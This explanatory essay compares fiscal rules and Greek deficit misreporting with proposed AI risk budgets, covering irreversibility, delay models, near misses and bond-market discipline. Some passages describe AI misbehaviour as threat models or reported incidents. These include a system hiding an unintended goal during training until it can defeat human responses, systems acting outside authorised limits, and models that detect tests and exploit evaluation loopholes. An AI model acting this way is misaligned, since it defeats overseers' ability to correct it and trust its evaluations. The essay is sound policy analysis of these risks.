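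Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Society could still recover from such an event, whereas an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, even after many thousands of years. The paper cites Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry about a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. On those figures, humanity would eventually recover from about 98 percent of full-scale nuclear wars.

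Ord estimates a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the century. Recovery seems less likely because a capable AI system might actively prevent it. Shulman and Thornley describe how this could happen. A system trained to score well might acquire a goal that its developers did not intend. If it understood its situation, it could work out that being shut down or modified would frustrate that goal. It would then have reason to behave well in training and hide the goal until AI systems were powerful enough to defeat any human response. Developers would then lose their current ability to correct misbehaving systems by shutting them down or changing their training.

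Greece recovered because creditors accepted losses, foreign governments lent money and Greek voters replaced their leaders. Permanent loss of human control over AI would leave people and institutions unable to make such corrections, even if it did not kill everyone.

| Degree of loss | From excessive debt | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable at a price | Higher taxes to pay off a deficit | $1 billion of damage from a cyberattack |
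| Permanent for the people harmed | Additional infant deaths after a default | An attack that kills 50 people |
| Permanent for society | Loss of self-government, in rare cases | Permanent loss of human control, or extinction |

The contrast with public debt is therefore strongest for outcomes that are permanent for society, and a budget that counts every "catastrophe" alike would obscure it. Suppose one developer runs a 1 percent yearly risk of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and another runs a 1 percent yearly risk of permanently losing control of its models. The expected damage from the cyberattack is $10 million a year. A regulator could require the first developer to insure against it, and could handle an overshoot much as the EU handles an excessive deficit, with a plan for getting back under the limit. Insurance against permanent loss of control would be useless, because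 there might be nobody able to pay or collect on a claim.

The two kinds of risk need separate limits. The boundary between them will be hard to draw, because a model stolen for ordinary fraud might later cause much worse harm.

### The value of waiting to find out

Irreversibility matters most when people expect to learn something before they have to act. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974. Someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping that chance.

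In an invented example, a developer has an AI system it could use for two years. If the system is safe, it yields 10 a year. It has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case it yields nothing and causes a loss of 1,000 as soon as the developer deploys it. A year of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe.

- Deploying now: 0.98 × 20 - 0.02 × 1,000 = -0.4
- Testing for a year, then deploying only if safe: 0.98 × 10 = 9.8

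Without the test, waiting would be pointless. A developer that deployed in the second year would face the same expected loss of 20 for only one year of income, which comes to -10.2. It would do better never to deploy and get 0, so the entire 9.8 is quasi-option value.

Now suppose that someone can repair the same damage for 50. Deploying immediately is worth 0.98 × 20 - 0.02 × 50, or 18.6, and waiting is still worth 9.8. The test would save the developer an expected repair bill of 1 but cost it a year's income. Waiting is worth more only if the loss exceeds 490.

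A government that borrows too much can usually study what went wrong and borrow less next time, but a developer whose system has taken permanent control has no later chance to apply what it has learned. This supports being stricter about overshoots that could cause permanent losses.

The example favors caution, though, because it assumes that waiting costs only a year's income and that a year of testing settles the matter. Both assumptions can be disputed.

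### Delay also has permanent costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that AI far beyond human ability could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so with each year of delay many people would die whom the technology might have saved. About 62 million people die each year at the current rate. Bostrom therefore compares developing such AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rejecting the comparison to Russian roulette.

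His simplest calculation concerns people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Suppose safe superintelligence would hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy if (1 - x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

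The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk over time. Rearranging his solution gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

risk at launch = (m0 - m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate today, 1/40 or 0.025, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.0007, and r is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives a risk of about 19 percent. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, and about 2 percent of people would lose their chance of a longer life by dying during the wait. The best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20 percent and a little over nine years if it is 50 percent.

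These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. If only existing people count, the harm of an existential catastrophe is the sum of their individual losses, and its permanence for society adds nothing to that sum.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) looks instead at the survival of humanity. In Bostrom's summary, it is best to delay AGI until another year of safety research would reduce AI risk by no more than the risk from other dangers that year. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war, which together come to about 0.03 percent a year. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and research again removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the model implies waiting about 40 years, until the risk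 is down to 0.3 percent.

Neither eight months nor 40 years is a forecast, and safety research is unlikely to keep up a steady pace for four decades. Binder's own estimates, also speculative, suggested that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The two results differ because one calculation ignores everyone who might live later and the other ignores everyone who dies during the wait. It seems reasonable to give weight to both groups, which would justify a longer delay than Bostrom's while still counting the deaths during the wait as a loss.

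Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless regards Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Delay can also let a less careful rival take the lead. In the two-year example, a rival might use the year's wait to deploy first and cause a permanent loss of 1,000 that the developer would have prevented by going first. If the chance of this is about 1 percent, waiting is no better than deploying immediately. The argument for waiting therefore depends on delay being safer, which the developer has to show in each case.

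Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use part of its lead for precautions, because the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months. Longer, government-imposed pauses could drive work into secret or military projects. They could also let hardware and algorithms improve until a sudden restart became more dangerous than steady progress. In the worst case, he warns, a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. A ban that was never lifted would also be a permanent loss for society, but people can repeal a ban as long as they remain in control.

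Money can buy some safety without any delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from US policymakers' value of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger would arrive over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones notes for comparison that the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to counter a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

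Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on safety in most of the scenarios considered, without giving any value to future generations. A country that overspends on safety loses only money, so the mistake is repairable. Spending is therefore a better first resort than delay, although it cannot always replace time, because some research has to wait for the results of earlier research.

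### When only the finished system can teach the lesson

The two-year example also assumed that a year of testing would reveal the truth. But researchers may not be able to learn much about an advanced system before it exists. Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until then, followed by a burst lasting weeks or months once researchers can experiment on the system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow down. He therefore favours moving quickly to a capable system and pausing briefly before full deployment.

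In Gan's model, an early pause is better than a late one, because a company that pauses late already has a dangerous AI system. In Bostrom's calculations, the AI risk comes at launch, so a finished system does no harm while its developer studies it. If unreleased systems can escape or attack their surroundings, his case for rushing to the late stage is much weaker.

A developer may also learn little from a passed safety test. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. If a developer thinks its system is equally likely to carry a 10 percent or a 20 percent risk, one passed test lowers the chance that it is the riskier kind only from 50 to 47 percent. Testing still improves the outcome on average in the model, mainly because very dangerous systems fail repeatedly.

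In the two-year example, an imperfect test can eliminate the benefit of waiting. If a year of testing caught only half of all unsafe systems, testing and then deploying would be worth 9.8 - 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or -0.2, so the developer would do better to keep the system switched off.

Some faults may appear only when many people use a system, so a small release may be the best test for them. Suppose the developer releases its system to 5 percent of users for the first year and to everyone in the second year if nothing goes wrong. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, an unsafe system does damage of 50 before the developer withdraws it. The plan is worth 0.98 × 10.5 - 0.02 × 50, or 9.3, which is nearly as good as a perfect test. But if even a small release could lead to permanent loss of control, the developer risks the full 1,000, and the same plan is worth -9.7.

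## Detecting and correcting a breach after the event

Governments exceed their fiscal limits nearly half the time, and fiscal rules survive because people can see the breaches. Statisticians publish the deficit, the government admits or disputes the breach, and it usually has several years to get back under the limit. This process depends on having a reasonably reliable figure after the year ends, which a risk budget would not have.

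### How often governments exceed their limits

The widest data on breaches come from the IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, in which Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) subtract each country's limit from its actual deficit or debt, as a share of GDP, and count any positive result as an overshoot. Between 2004 and 2024, countries were over their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and over their debt limits 44 percent of the time. In 2020, when the pandemic struck, more than 80 percent of countries with deficit rules exceeded their limits.

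Overshoots are often large. Five years after the pandemic began, deficits were still above their limits in about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging and developing ones, by a median of 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP. Debt has passed its ceiling in most countries, by an average of 25 percent of GDP, according to IMF research that Conversable Economist quotes.

Overshoots of deficit and debt limits fade slowly. Alonso and colleagues estimate that a country over its deficit limit carries about 58 percent of its deviation into the following year. If its deviations average zero over time, a typical overshoot of 1.9 percent of GDP shrinks to 1.1 percent after one year and about 0.2 percent after four. For debt, the proportion carried over is 87 percent, so a quarter of an overshoot remains after ten years.

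Exceeding a limit isn't always illegal. The government may have invoked an escape clause, or the limit may bind only from some later date. But the pandemic doesn't explain everything. Before it, about 60 percent of advanced economies failed to comply with their debt rules and about 20 percent exceeded their deficit limits. (Alonso and colleagues give the period as 2009 to 2019, whereas a summary of their paper by the IMF (2025) gives 2014 to 2019.)

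The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* follows EU members' performance against four fiscal rules from 1998 to 2025. It uses numerical criteria and leaves legal arguments aside, but the criteria are rather forgiving. A deficit above 3 percent of GDP still counts as compliant if the excess is at most 0.5 percentage points and lasts only one year, so Bulgaria's 3.5 percent deficit in 2025 would have complied if the excess had lasted only that year. From 2025, a country with debt above 90 percent of GDP complies if its debt ratio falls by at least one point a year. Greece can therefore comply with debt of around 145 percent, more than twice the reference value of 60 percent.

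Even with such allowances, member states complied in only slightly more than half of all cases between 1998 and 2021. They also seem to have used all the leeway they were given. After 2011 the EU overlooked deviations of up to 0.5 percent of GDP from two of the rules, and the average shortfall among countries that missed those rules settled near 0.5 percent.

About a third of countries now specify what a government must do after a breach, up from 4 percent in 2000, according to the IMF. Slovakia freezes public-sector wages if debt exceeds 53 percent of GDP and makes further spending cuts if it exceeds 55 percent. Switzerland keeps an account of past deviations, and once the shortfall passes 6 percent of spending, the government must correct it within three annual budgets. Georgia and Panama are more lenient. They require a return to the limits within a few years, but their governments don't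 necessarily have to make up for the excess deficits in between (Davoodi et al., 2022, in an earlier *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*). Leaving those deficits uncorrected is like resetting a risk budget after a breach, and a country can usually afford to do it.

### How Greece's false deficit came to light

An outturn is the figure officials record after a period ends, as opposed to the forecast they made before it. Most EU countries report the previous year's state budget in April and make some revisions in October, according to the European Commission's *Annex 1* (2010) to a report on Greek statistics. These revisions are normally small.

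In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government raised its forecast of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP. A European Commission report published the following January described "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities", according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had expressed a formal reservation about the Greek data on 21 October and had not withdrawn it by February, when the Council of the European Union (2010) gave its opinion on Greece's plans. A Council decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, put the deficit at 12¾ percent, subject to further revision, and the figure was later raised again.

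In May 2000 an official report estimated Greece's 1999 deficit at 1.6 percent of GDP. According to *The Greek data crises*, the figure eventually rose to 5.8 percent after Eurostat intervened and a government that took office in 2004 ordered an audit. By then Greece had been in the euro area for three years, although a deficit of that size should have kept it out.

The true deficit figure can come out too late to reverse decisions that relied on the false one, but it does tend to come out, because a deficit leaves evidence outside the finance ministry. Lenders expect repayment, and suppliers keep their unpaid invoices. An auditor who distrusts the ministry can add up what they are owed.

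Some fiscal rules rely on quantities that nobody can observe, such as the deficit adjusted for the business cycle. Gordo argues in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules* that unreliable estimates of these quantities made non-compliance easier to justify. But the unadjusted deficit and the debt can still be observed and used as a check.

### Why a quiet year proves little about risk

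Suppose one assessor puts a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 percent a month and another puts it at 0.1 percent. A year then passes without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 89 percent if the first assessor is right and 99 percent if the second is. Someone who thought the two estimates equally credible at the start should now give the lower one a probability of 53 percent. A year without a catastrophe therefore barely helps to decide between estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

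How long would be enough? To show with 95 percent confidence that the hazard is below 1 percent a month, the clean record must be so long that a hazard of 1 percent would produce it less than 5 percent of the time:

0.99^n < 0.05, which requires n = 299 months

Showing that a company's monthly hazard is below 1 percent would take almost 25 years without an event. As a rule of thumb, the number of event-free months needed is 3 divided by the monthly hazard, so showing that the hazard is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 months, or 250 years. Pooling the records of three companies would cut the 25 years to a little over eight, but only if all three had the same hazard.

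The hazard would also have to stay constant, which is unlikely when the technology is changing. In Gan's scenario of full-speed development, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes after month 15. The chance of reaching month 15 without a catastrophe is 71 percent, but the chance of one in the remaining three months is then 65 percent. A regulator who judged the danger by the first 15 months would badly underestimate it.

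A catastrophe wouldn't settle whether a company had kept to a risk budget of 1 percent, because one could happen even at that level. A company running a 4 percent risk would usually avoid a catastrophe, so the absence of one wouldn't settle it either. If a regulator had thought the two risk levels equally likely, then after a catastrophe it should consider 4 percent four times as likely as 1 percent. That is fairly strong evidence of an overshoot, but there may be no survivors to act on it.

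Continuous monitoring could give a regulator a more up-to-date estimate of risk, but it would not provide an outturn. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that watches how an AI system interacts with its surroundings and keeps updating estimates of the risk from its data, hardware and models. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the regulated system will stay within a risk budget. The software infers risk from behaviour, starting from ratings based on prior knowledge of the components, and they acknowledge that it does not observe the risk itself or the probabilities of harmful outcomes.

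The AI Futures Project concludes that risk assessments have to be forward-looking, because evaluating a company afterwards doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. It adds that new algorithms and much more capable models could change the situation quickly, so assessors would have to predict how the company will operate during the coming period. For example, they would ask what the company will do if its next training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if it catches a model trying to gain unmonitored access to its data centre.

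Afterwards, a regulator can check whether the company followed its plans. Skipping a promised test is a breach that an inspector can document, much like an unreported loan. But the inspector cannot establish whether following the plans exactly carried a risk of 1 percent or 5 percent.

### How far apart the estimates are

Fiscal forecasters make mistakes, but they can compare their forecasts with the actual figures every year. People who forecast AI catastrophe can't do this. The estimates that Gan cites range from the 5 to 10 percent typical of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent.

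| Estimate | Event | Period | Hazard per company if it all fell within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months of full-speed development | 2.6% a month |
| 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | Until 2100 | 0.5% a month |
| 5 to 10% | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date in most versions of the question | 0.1 to 0.2% a month |

The estimates differ partly because they address different questions. The 75 percent assumes full-speed development, whereas the 25 percent, which the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022, has to allow for the possibility that AI never advances that fast this century. For comparison, the last column removes the difference in timing by assigning each probability to the same 18 months, and divides the hazard equally among three companies. This favors the view that the forecasters agree, since it assumes that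 the lower estimates concern the same dangerous period.

Even so, the highest and lowest hazards differ by a factor of 27. Under a cap of 1 percent a month, one assessor would find a company far over its limit while another would find it using a tenth of its allowance. The simple average of the three estimates (2.6, 0.5 and 0.1 percent) is just under 1.1 percent, which is over the cap. Giving the lowest estimate double weight reduces the average to 0.8 percent, which would put the company within the cap even though its conduct had not changed.

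Humanity's survival through the 18 months would be evidence for the lower risk estimate, but it would come only after the period covered by the cap had ended. The chance of survival is 25 percent if the risk is 75 percent, and 95 percent if the risk is 5 percent, so survival is 3.8 times as likely under the lower estimate.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A regulator who sets a risk budget is acting early and has to accept that the official figure may be badly wrong.

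### What near misses can add

Regulators can learn about the probability of a catastrophe from near misses. Serious accidents usually require several failures at once, and in a near miss only some of them occur. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month then produces an average of six near misses a year, and a hazard of 0.1 percent produces 0.6. The chance of a year with no near misses is 0.2 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second. Such a year would therefore favour the lower hazard by about 220 to one, whereas a year with no catastrophe would barely favour it.

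Damage to a reactor core is too rare for its frequency to be clear from accidents alone, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for decades also studied precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. For each event, such as the loss of a plant's outside power supply, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that its remaining safety systems would have failed too. If that chance is at least one in a million, they classify the event as a precursor. Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough estimate of how often to expect core damage.

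A hypothetical fleet has run for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage. From this record alone, the rule of thumb above gives only an upper limit on the rate of core damage, 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. But the fleet has also had 50 power losses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one worse event with a 1 in 100 chance. These chances add up to 0.015, so the estimated rate is 1.5 per 100,000 reactor-years, 200 times lower than the limit from the clean record.

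The calculation depends on knowing how the remaining safety systems perform. For instance, plant operators regularly start their emergency generators, so engineers have a record of how often the generators fail.

#### What the AI incidents of 2026 can show

AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their systems acted outside authorised limits. These incidents are the obvious candidates for precursors of a loss of control. They show that some of the early steps towards a loss of control happen in practice, so any estimate that put the probability of those steps near zero was too low. If a system gets past a barrier before anyone notices, assessors also gain evidence about how reliable that barrier is.

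Incidents provide much less evidence about the probability of the remaining steps to catastrophe. With twelve comparable incidents a year, the annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing into one, and about 11 percent if the chance is 1 in 100. Two assessors could agree on every fact about the incidents and still produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of about 100, because no one has a record of how often humanity regains control from an AI system that is seriously trying to keep it.

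AI safeguards may also fail together, because a system that has evaded one may well have the skills to evade the next. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in 1,000. If a system that defeats one safeguard instead has an even chance of defeating each of the others, all three fail one time in 40.

Incident counts could still be useful for following a trend. If the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe stays roughly constant, twice as many incidents mean twice the hazard, whatever that chance is. But developers might report twice as many incidents because their monitoring has improved, and a new generation of models could cause fewer but more dangerous incidents.

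The absence of incidents is also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Companies would also have a motive to overlook near misses if each one counted against their risk budget, as Greek officials had a motive to understate the deficit. An inspector with good access might find near misses that a company didn't report, but would probably miss anything a model had hidden from the company.

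Near misses therefore provide some evidence about catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, and regulators should collect reports of them. For AI, though, they narrow the range of reasonable risk estimates far less than they do for reactors, and they can't yet provide the estimate required for a budget.

### How many breaches could a risk budget bear?

A risk budget of 1 percent a year allows a cumulative risk of 9.6 percent over ten years. If a developer exceeded its limit about as often as governments exceed their deficit limits, it would do so in roughly five of those years. If the risk were 4 percent in each of those five years and 1 percent in each of the others, the cumulative risk would be 22.5 percent.

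The size of the breaches matters as much as their number. Suppose the public would accept one extra percentage point of risk over the decade, for a total of 10.6 percent. That would allow two years at 1.5 percent, but not a single year at 4 percent unless the developer offset it later. The tolerable rate of large breaches is therefore close to zero for a budget that covers permanent loss of control, but much higher for one that covers repairable damage.

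A regulator who expected companies to behave like governments could set the limit lower from the start. If a company exceeds its limit 47 percent of the time and runs four times the permitted risk when it does, its average risk is 0.53 + 0.47 × 4, or about 2.4 times the limit. Keeping the average at 1 percent a year would require a limit of about 0.4 percent. This assumes companies wouldn't break the stricter limit more often or by a larger multiple, which seems optimistic.

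Honest companies could exceed the limit just as often without knowing it. Suppose a company's true risk is equally likely to be three times the official estimate or a third of it. If every company kept its estimated risk at exactly 1 percent, all would appear to comply, but half would be running a risk of 3 percent. The average true risk would be about 1.7 percent, so even with full compliance, the limit on estimated risk would have to be 0.6 percent to keep the average true risk at 1 percent. The limit has to include that correction from the start, because no later audit will reveal which companies exceeded 1 percent.

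## How bond markets discipline governments, and how well

Governments that overspend face pressure from their lenders as well as from whoever enforces the fiscal rules. As a government's risk of default rises, lenders charge it higher interest or stop lending to it, which economists call market discipline. Lenders can do this before anyone has established that the government broke a rule, so market discipline could in principle make up for weak enforcement, though economists disagree about how far it does.

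### From default risk to the budget

The pressure starts with the people who lose money in a default. Someone with money to lend can buy a safe bond or a risky one, and will want extra interest for taking the risk. Iara and Wolff (2010), in *Rules and risk in the euro area*, a paper for the European Commission, write down the condition that makes the two bonds equally attractive:

1 + safe rate = (1 - chance of default) × (1 + risky rate)

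If the safe rate is 2 percent and a government has a 3 percent chance of defaulting within the year, it has to offer lenders about 5.2 percent. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safer one. This calculation assumes that lenders lose everything in a default. If they expect to lose 60 percent, roughly what Greece's creditors lost in 2012, the spread is about 1.9 points.

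Lenders who dislike uncertainty want more than compensation for the average loss. Iara and Wolff allow for this by multiplying the chance of default by a factor that rises when investors around the world become nervous. A government's spread can therefore rise even if its own finances haven't changed.

The higher rate raises a government's interest costs gradually, because bonds it has already sold keep their old rate. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP and refinances an eighth of its debt each year. If the rate on its new bonds rises by 2 percentage points, it pays an extra 0.25 percent of GDP in the first year and an extra 2 percent a year once it has replaced all the old bonds.

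Businesses may suffer sooner. *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads* (Acalin, Martinez and Roch, 2025) cites an estimate that a 1-point rise in a government's spread raises firms' borrowing costs by 0.6 points. By the same estimate, Italy's output would have fallen by 3.1 percent instead of 6.3 percent in the 2012 crisis if its spread had not risen.

The last step is political. The government raises taxes or cuts spending, lenders see less risk, and the spread falls again.

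### Lane's four conditions

Lane (1993), in *Market Discipline*, gives four conditions under which this process can prevent unsustainable borrowing:

- **Capital markets are open.** A government that can make its country's banks buy its bonds doesn't have to pay the rate that willing lenders would ask.
- **Lenders know what the borrower already owes.** Greece's lenders didn't until October 2009, when the true size of its deficit began to emerge.
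- **Nobody expects a bailout.** In the example above, if lenders thought there was a 90 percent chance that other governments would repay them after a default, the spread would shrink from 1.9 points to about 0.2.
- **The borrower responds.** A government that expects to lose the next election may prefer to keep borrowing at the higher rate and leave the bill to its successor.

The first three conditions determine whether the spread reflects the danger. Without the fourth, even an accurate spread only makes the debt more expensive.

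### The British bond sell-off of 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts (Dunton, 2022, *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout 'unprecedented'*). Investors began selling British government bonds, known as gilts. A gilt's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields rise when prices fall. The government then has to offer similar returns on new debt.

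Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the following weeks in two letters to Parliament. The first, dated 5 October (Cunliffe 2022), covers September, and the second, dated 18 October (Cunliffe 2022), covers the rest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces the tax cuts, and long-term yields rise by 0.3 points |
| 26 September | The 30-year yield rises by about 0.5 points |
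| 27 September | The 30-year yield falls by 0.2 points in the morning, then rises by 0.67 points by the evening |
| 28 September | The Bank of England says it will buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield falls by more than 1 point |
| 10 October | The Bank doubles its daily limit to £10 billion, and Kwarteng brings forward an official economic and fiscal forecast |
| 14 October | Jeremy Hunt becomes chancellor, the government cancels a corporation tax cut, and the Bank makes its last purchases |
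| 17 October | Hunt reverses several more of the measures |

The 30-year yield rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. The largest single-day rise since at least 2000 had been 0.29 points. By about 18 October the government had reversed almost all of the unfunded tax cuts, according to Pensions Expert.

Lenders made a government drop the centrepiece of its budget in under four weeks, whereas the EU's formal procedures take years. But the bond yield was a poor measure of how dangerous the budget was, because much of the selling came from pension investments that had financial problems of their own.

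Many British pension schemes held gilts through funds that had bought them partly with borrowed money. In a simplified version of Cunliffe's example, a fund owns gilts worth 100 and owes 50. If gilt prices fall by 30 percent, its gilts are worth 70, it still owes 50, and its capital has fallen from 50 to 20. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it must get 15 from its pension schemes or sell gilts worth 30. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further and the funds have to sell more.

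On 26 September, fund managers' warnings to the Bank implied at least £50 billion of extra sales within a short time, in a market where investors normally traded £12 billion a day. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in its first six auctions, so the promise to buy was apparently enough to stop most of the panic. The promise reversed more than 1 percentage point of the rise in yields in a day, so forced selling and the fear of it probably explain a large part of the original 1.6-point rise.

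Default was also not the main worry. A government that borrows in its own currency can print money to repay its debts, so its lenders have more reason to fear inflation, as Rommerskirchen (2015) points out in *Debt and Punishment*. The British case therefore supports a broad version of market discipline, in which lenders react to any policy that could make their bonds worth less. Lenders could also react unusually easily in this case, because the government announced a large change on a single day. When debt builds up over many years, investors have no single moment at which to react together.

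### Whether fiscal rules make borrowing cheaper

If lenders value fiscal rules, governments have a financial reason to adopt and perhaps obey them. Iara and Wolff looked for this effect in the spreads that ten euro area countries paid over Germany between 1999 and 2009. They scored each country's national rules from 0 to 10, based on their legal force, how much room they left for changing targets, monitoring, enforcement and media attention. Greece had no national rule and scored 0, while Germany scored about 7.

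Stronger rules made no measurable difference to spreads on average, but they lowered spreads when investors were nervous, which Iara and Wolff measured by the extra interest that lower-rated American companies paid compared with the US government. They estimate that at the peak of the financial crisis in 2009, rules as strong as Germany's would have lowered the spread by 0.55 percentage points for Greece, up to 0.5 for Portugal and up to 0.4 for Ireland. They attribute this to rules narrowing the range of deficits lenders have to worry about, which matters only when lenders are unwilling to bear uncertainty.

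These estimates rest on little evidence, because most countries' rules hardly changed during the period. The model also fit much worse when lenders became most alarmed. One version explained 86 percent of the variation in spreads up to 2009, but only 42 percent after Iara and Wolff added preliminary figures for 2010, when the Greek crisis broke out.

Afonso and Jalles (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Government Financing Costs*, used a much larger panel of 34 advanced and 19 emerging economies from 1980 to 2016. They found that spreads fell by 1.2 to 1.8 points over the short and medium term after a country adopted a fiscal rule. The result comes mostly from the advanced economies. They also found lower spreads where someone outside the government monitored compliance.

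Acalin and colleagues studied fiscal rules that automatically trigger specific measures after a breach, which they found in only six countries: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. They compared each country with a weighted mix of similar countries, as in the research on defaults. Within a year of the six countries adopting their rules, spreads fell by a median of about 25 percent, or 0.75 percentage points for the average country in the sample.

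Costa Rica's rule slows the growth of public spending as debt rises and, once debt passes 60 percent of GDP, also limits increases in pensions and public salaries. The country's spread was above 5 percentage points when the legislature approved the rule in December 2018. It then fell by about 1.5 points, rose above 9 during the pandemic and was down to about 2 by 2025. But Costa Rica also received several IMF loans from 2020 onwards, so it is hard to tell how much of the later fall the rule caused.

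#### Rules or preferences?

Countries that adopt strict rules may be the ones that would have borrowed cautiously anyway. Suppose half of all countries are thrifty and pay a spread of 0.3 percentage points, while the other half pay 1.3. Suppose also that 80 percent of the thrifty countries have fiscal rules, but only 20 percent of the others do. The countries with rules then pay an average of 0.5 points and those without pay 1.1. Rules would seem to save governments 0.6 points even if they had no effect.

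In *Sovereign Risk Premia*, a study for the German research institute ZEW, Heinemann, Osterloh and Kalb examined how fiscal rules affected government borrowing costs in EU countries between 1992 and 2008. When they added indicators of each country's "stability culture", such as its past record, the character of its governments and how far its people trusted one another, the measured effect of the rules shrank. They conclude that the most stability-minded countries would have had much the same reputation with lenders without the rules.

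They also found that rules reduced spreads more in countries with a poor history of stability. This makes sense, because investors learn more from a promise when they doubt the government's intentions. Afonso and Jalles found nearly the opposite, that rules lowered borrowing costs for the more fiscally responsible countries. The two studies cover different countries and periods, and neither settles the question.

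Heinemann and colleagues also review research on regional governments, where the estimates are much smaller. Some early American studies found sizeable effects, but they relied on a survey that asked 25 bond traders to value hypothetical bonds. A later study used market data and found that rules saved US states about 0.03 points.

| Borrowers | Estimated reduction in the spread | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
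| US states, from market data | 0.02 to 0.03 points | Heinemann and colleagues |
| Swiss cantons with strong rules | More than 0.1 points | Heinemann and colleagues |
| Greece, Portugal and Ireland at the 2009 peak | 0.4 to 0.55 points | Iara and Wolff |
| Six countries with automatic corrections | 0.75 points | Acalin and colleagues |
| 53 advanced and emerging economies | 1.2 to 1.8 points | Afonso and Jalles |

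The highest estimates are roughly 50 times the lowest. Some of the gap reflects real differences, since a country in a panic has much more to gain from reassuring lenders than an American state does in an ordinary year. Lenders probably charge somewhat lower interest to a government with a fiscal rule, especially one with legal force and automatic consequences, but nobody can say with confidence how much lower.

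### Whether governments respond

Rommerskirchen argues that higher borrowing costs discipline a government only if it changes its policy in response. Most research on market discipline examines only whether lenders charge riskier governments more. She studied both the lenders' and the governments' responses in 27 EU countries between 1992 and 2007, using the cost of servicing debt to measure what lenders charged.

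Rommerskirchen found that as countries moved towards monetary union, lenders reacted slightly less to fiscal policy, but governments reacted more strongly to what lenders charged. A government in the euro area can't print money to pay its debts, so it has to adjust its budget instead. The governments' stronger reaction goes against the usual view, which was that sharing a currency weakened discipline because governments counted on one another for a bailout. Her data end in 2007, so they don't show how governments respond when lenders panic.

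*A Quest Between Fiscal and Market Discipline* (Agnello, Castro and Sousa, 2019) compares the influence of lenders with that of fiscal rules. It uses data from up to 71 countries between 1985 and 2015 to estimate how a government's budget balance, adjusted for the business cycle, responded to the previous year's debt, growth, fiscal rules and market signals. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its results may change.

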